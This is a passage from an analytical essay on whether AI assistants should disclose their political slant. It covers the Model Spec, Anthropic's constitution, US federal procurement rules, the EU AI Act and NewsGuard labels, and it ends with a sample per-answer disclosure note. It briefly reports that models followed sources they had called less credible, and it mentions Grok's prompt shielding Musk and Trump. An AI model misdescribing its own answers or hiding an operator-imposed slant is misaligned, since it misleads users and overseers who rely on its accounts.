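The Spec also changes often. In August 2026, OpenAI added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update on October 29, 2026, that clarified guidance on subjects including memory and personalization. Anyone relying on a commitment from October 2025 has to check it against the later versions.

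Anthropic's standards for political even-handedness don't bind businesses that build on Claude. Mor and colleagues quote a passage from the January 2026 constitution that lets a business have Claude adopt a different persona, withhold certain information and "respond in different ways than it typically would". A business can't have Claude abandon its core principles or claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. These limits protect users from some kinds of deception, but a business can still give Claude a political viewpoint.

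Some businesses have good reasons to make an assistant one-sided, for example in an app for debate practice, and others want to keep competitors from copying their prompts. Either kind of business could tell users that it has instructed the assistant to take a side and still keep the text of its prompt secret.

### What US agencies can ask vendors to disclose

President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find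 out about them.

The last condition allows for disclosure. Trump ordered the budget office to let vendors comply by revealing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid demanding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On this reading, a vendor can comply by disclosing a slant instead of removing it. But the order also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", so it isn't clear that an openly partisan model would qualify. The rule on built-in judgments covers only intentional ones, so it doesn't require a vendor to disclose a lean that came from the training text and that nobody chose.

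The order itself takes a side in a political dispute. It gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. Many social scientists treat both as research subjects. An official who judged neutrality by this text would be using a standard that about half the country might reject.

The budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It repeats both principles but leaves out the reference to diversity programmes. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a summary document about the model, system or data. An agency that needs more can ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made by third parties,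 and the methods and results of bias tests such as paired prompts. The guidance singles out prompts that set how a model handles information that is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation", which comes close to asking vendors to disclose the neutral baseline.

Vendors must give these documents to the agency, but the guidance does not require anyone to publish them. An agency could know exactly how a public-facing chatbot handles disputed questions while its users see only a tutorial. This fits poorly with the order's condition that the end user should have ready access to any built-in judgments. The guidance also expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

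Agencies have written the guidance into contracts in different ways. The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, comes closest of these texts to regulating a neutral baseline directly. Under it, a model's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly requests a perspective. Contractors must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and, if the government asks, describe the system prompts that materially affect behavior. The operative clause has no exception for a slant the contractor has disclosed, although the department's definition of neutrality does. The clause doesn't apply to the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate the department's laboratories.

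The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, wrote several versions of a proposed AI contract clause. The March 2026 draft referred to "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped that phrase but still required contractors to develop and monitor models in line with the unbiased AI principles.

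The contractors' association CGP (2026) objected in August that most contractors build on or use models made by others. They generally can't guarantee that those models are neutral, or compel developers to disclose as much about intermediate steps as the draft required. This is an obstacle to any disclosure rule that applies to the business closest to the user, because that business may not have the information it must disclose.

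The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity on factual questions, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. But the government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a formal rulemaking will follow.

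The order and the budget office guidance still stand, so the new clause changes the contract wording more than the policy. But it relies less on vendors' disclosures and more on officials' test results. A vendor that had openly declared a slant could apparently still fail the tests, and officials would decide what counts as ideological. None of this applies to people using ChatGPT at home, since Trump's order says the government should hesitate to regulate how private models work.

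### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require an assistant to be politically neutral or to tell users about its viewpoint. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but a student using a homework app already knows that and would learn nothing about the assistant's viewpoint from being told.

The most relevant duty is in Article 53, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template asks larger companies to list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Such a list could show that a model was trained on a particular newspaper's site, but not what it learned there or which newspapers it cites today. Developers must also keep technical documents for regulators on their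 main design choices and give a shorter set to businesses that build on the model, but users have no right to see either.

The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and it classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. An answer about a border that happens to lean one way is unlikely to fall under either rule. A developer could therefore comply with the Act without telling users which sources, positions and wording it chose.

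### Reliability labels from an outside company

ChatGPT and Gemini users can already see trust scores beside each source those assistants cite if they use NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month after a free trial. NewsGuard (2026) announced the feature on May 12, 2026. In its example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension shows a score of 15 out of 100 with a warning to "proceed with maximum caution".

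NewsGuard decides which sites to rate and what score each one gets, and the announcement describes no role for OpenAI or Google. The extension adds a score after the assistant has picked its sources, so it doesn't affect the choice. A reader who sees a score of 15 beside TASS learns something useful about TASS, but not why ChatGPT used it or which other sources it passed over.

The main objection is that a label brings in another baseline. A conservative who thinks that both ChatGPT and NewsGuard favour left-leaning outlets won't be reassured by a high NewsGuard score. NewsGuard can reply that it publishes its criteria and explains each score, so readers can see what they disagree with, whereas an assistant's search step shows them less. That is a good reason to offer labels as information, but a weaker reason to treat them as a neutral check on the assistant.

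A score for a whole outlet is also imprecise, because a careful report and a one-sided opinion column from the same newspaper get the same number. Letting users choose among several raters would show them where the raters disagree, although many people would probably pick one that agrees with them.

A company can also build an assistant around a stated policy on sources. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot that draws only on 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted, so users who distrust NewsGuard know to avoid it. But two answers drawn from the same publishers could still cover different positions and use different terms for the same people.

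### Why tell users at all

One argument for disclosure is that users should be able to decide for themselves how much to rely on an answer. If they learn that an answer about a border took its account of local conditions from a single advocacy group, they can look for another account. Without disclosure, a fluent answer gives them little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Disclosure also lets outsiders catch mistakes and abuses, even if most users never read it. For example, users spotted a line in Grok's prompt that shielded Musk and Trump, and xAI then removed it. But a published prompt doesn't reveal everything, as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions showed.

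Jay Rosen has long made a version of this argument about journalism. He borrowed the phrase "the view from nowhere" from the title of a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and uses it to criticise reporters who ask readers to trust them because they have no viewpoint. He would rather they say what their viewpoint is. The writer David Weinberger made a similar case in 2009 under the slogan "transparency is the new objectivity".

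Declaring a political leaning suits a columnist better than an assistant. Knowing that a columnist is conservative helps readers predict next week's column, but an assistant's leaning can vary by topic. A model that sounds moderate on Swedish issues may repeat official phrases about China, so an assistant that called itself "centre-left" would sometimes mislead its users. It can more honestly explain how it put a particular answer together.

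### A disclosure for one answer

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should let fewer people claim asylum at its southern border, and the assistant gives a 150-word answer. A note under this invented answer might read:

> The crossing figures in this answer come from US Customs and Border Protection, and the information on local conditions comes from Reuters and the El Paso Times. The answer covers the positions of the two main parties in Congress. It leaves out the positions that asylum should be ended altogether and that everyone who applies should be admitted. It uses "asylum seekers" for people who have filed a claim and "migrants" for others who crossed. The company running this service has given the assistant no instructions on immigration.

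A common objection to disclosure is that a model has no single lean to state, because what it treats as neutral changes with the language, topic and wording of the question. The note avoids this problem by describing only one answer, not the model. But users can't tell from the note whether the answer is slanted. An answer could cover both parties' positions and still give one of them two-thirds of the space. The developer could add a word count for each side, but would then have to defend whatever split it showed.

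Another objection is that people ignore notices. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for an invented social network, and 74 percent skipped its privacy policy. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child. Reliability labels have also had modest effects. When Kevin Aslett and colleagues got people to install NewsGuard's extension in 2020, the average quality of the news sites they visited didn't measurably improve, though it did for those who had been reading the least reliable sites.

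The sample note is only 66 words long, but that is 44 percent of the length of the answer above it. Few people would read such a note twenty times a day, and even fewer would if the assistant hid it behind a button.

Supporters of disclosure usually argue that it can work even if few people read it. After the United States required food labels to list trans fats in 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes, which also benefited shoppers who never read the labels. Researchers and journalists could likewise collect thousands of an assistant's disclosure notes and find that the assistant kept leaving out the same position. The comparison is limited because there is no way to measure which positions deserve a mention, as there is for trans fat.

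A more serious problem is that the note might be false. A model's behavior can differ from the published rules and from the model's own account of its answer. Schuster and colleagues, for example, found that models followed sources they had called less credible. The developer should therefore have ordinary software list the sources from the search log, including pages that the assistant opened but didn't cite. The model would still have to describe the positions and wording itself, and it wouldn't list an omitted position that it had never considered, such as processing asylum claims abroad.

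The line about instructions is the most useful part for the student with the homework app, and it doesn't require the business to publish its prompt. Someone would still have to decide which instructions the line should cover. An instruction to "stress the rule of law", for example, could easily change this answer even though it doesn't mention immigration.

Developers also worry that disclosure would help publishers manipulate which sources assistants use. The note adds little to that risk, since the answer already links to its sources. A full ranking of preferred outlets would be riskier, because a campaign could copy whatever the top sites have in common. But campaign sites got into assistants' answers in 2026 without any such list. A possible compromise is Google's approach to search, which is to publish the guidelines for the people who rate its results but keep its ranking formula secret.

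A note could also make people doubt a sound answer, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they warned people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The sample note contains no such warning, and it might even have the opposite effect by making a slanted answer seem thorough. Researchers could test this by showing people balanced and slanted answers, with and without the note, and checking whether the note helps them tell the two apart.

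The objection to NewsGuard's labels also applies to the note, because the note needs a baseline of its own. Naming two positions as left out suggests that those are the ones worth knowing about, and the list still omits the view that claims should be processed abroad. Attaching the note also marks the question as open. Under an answer about whether humans are warming the planet, a line headed "Positions covered" would hint at a second side that the evidence doesn't support. A better note there would be "This answer states the human cause as fact because nearly all climate scientists accept it." The developer still has to decide which questions get which kind of note, but a user who disagrees can see the decision and the reason for it.
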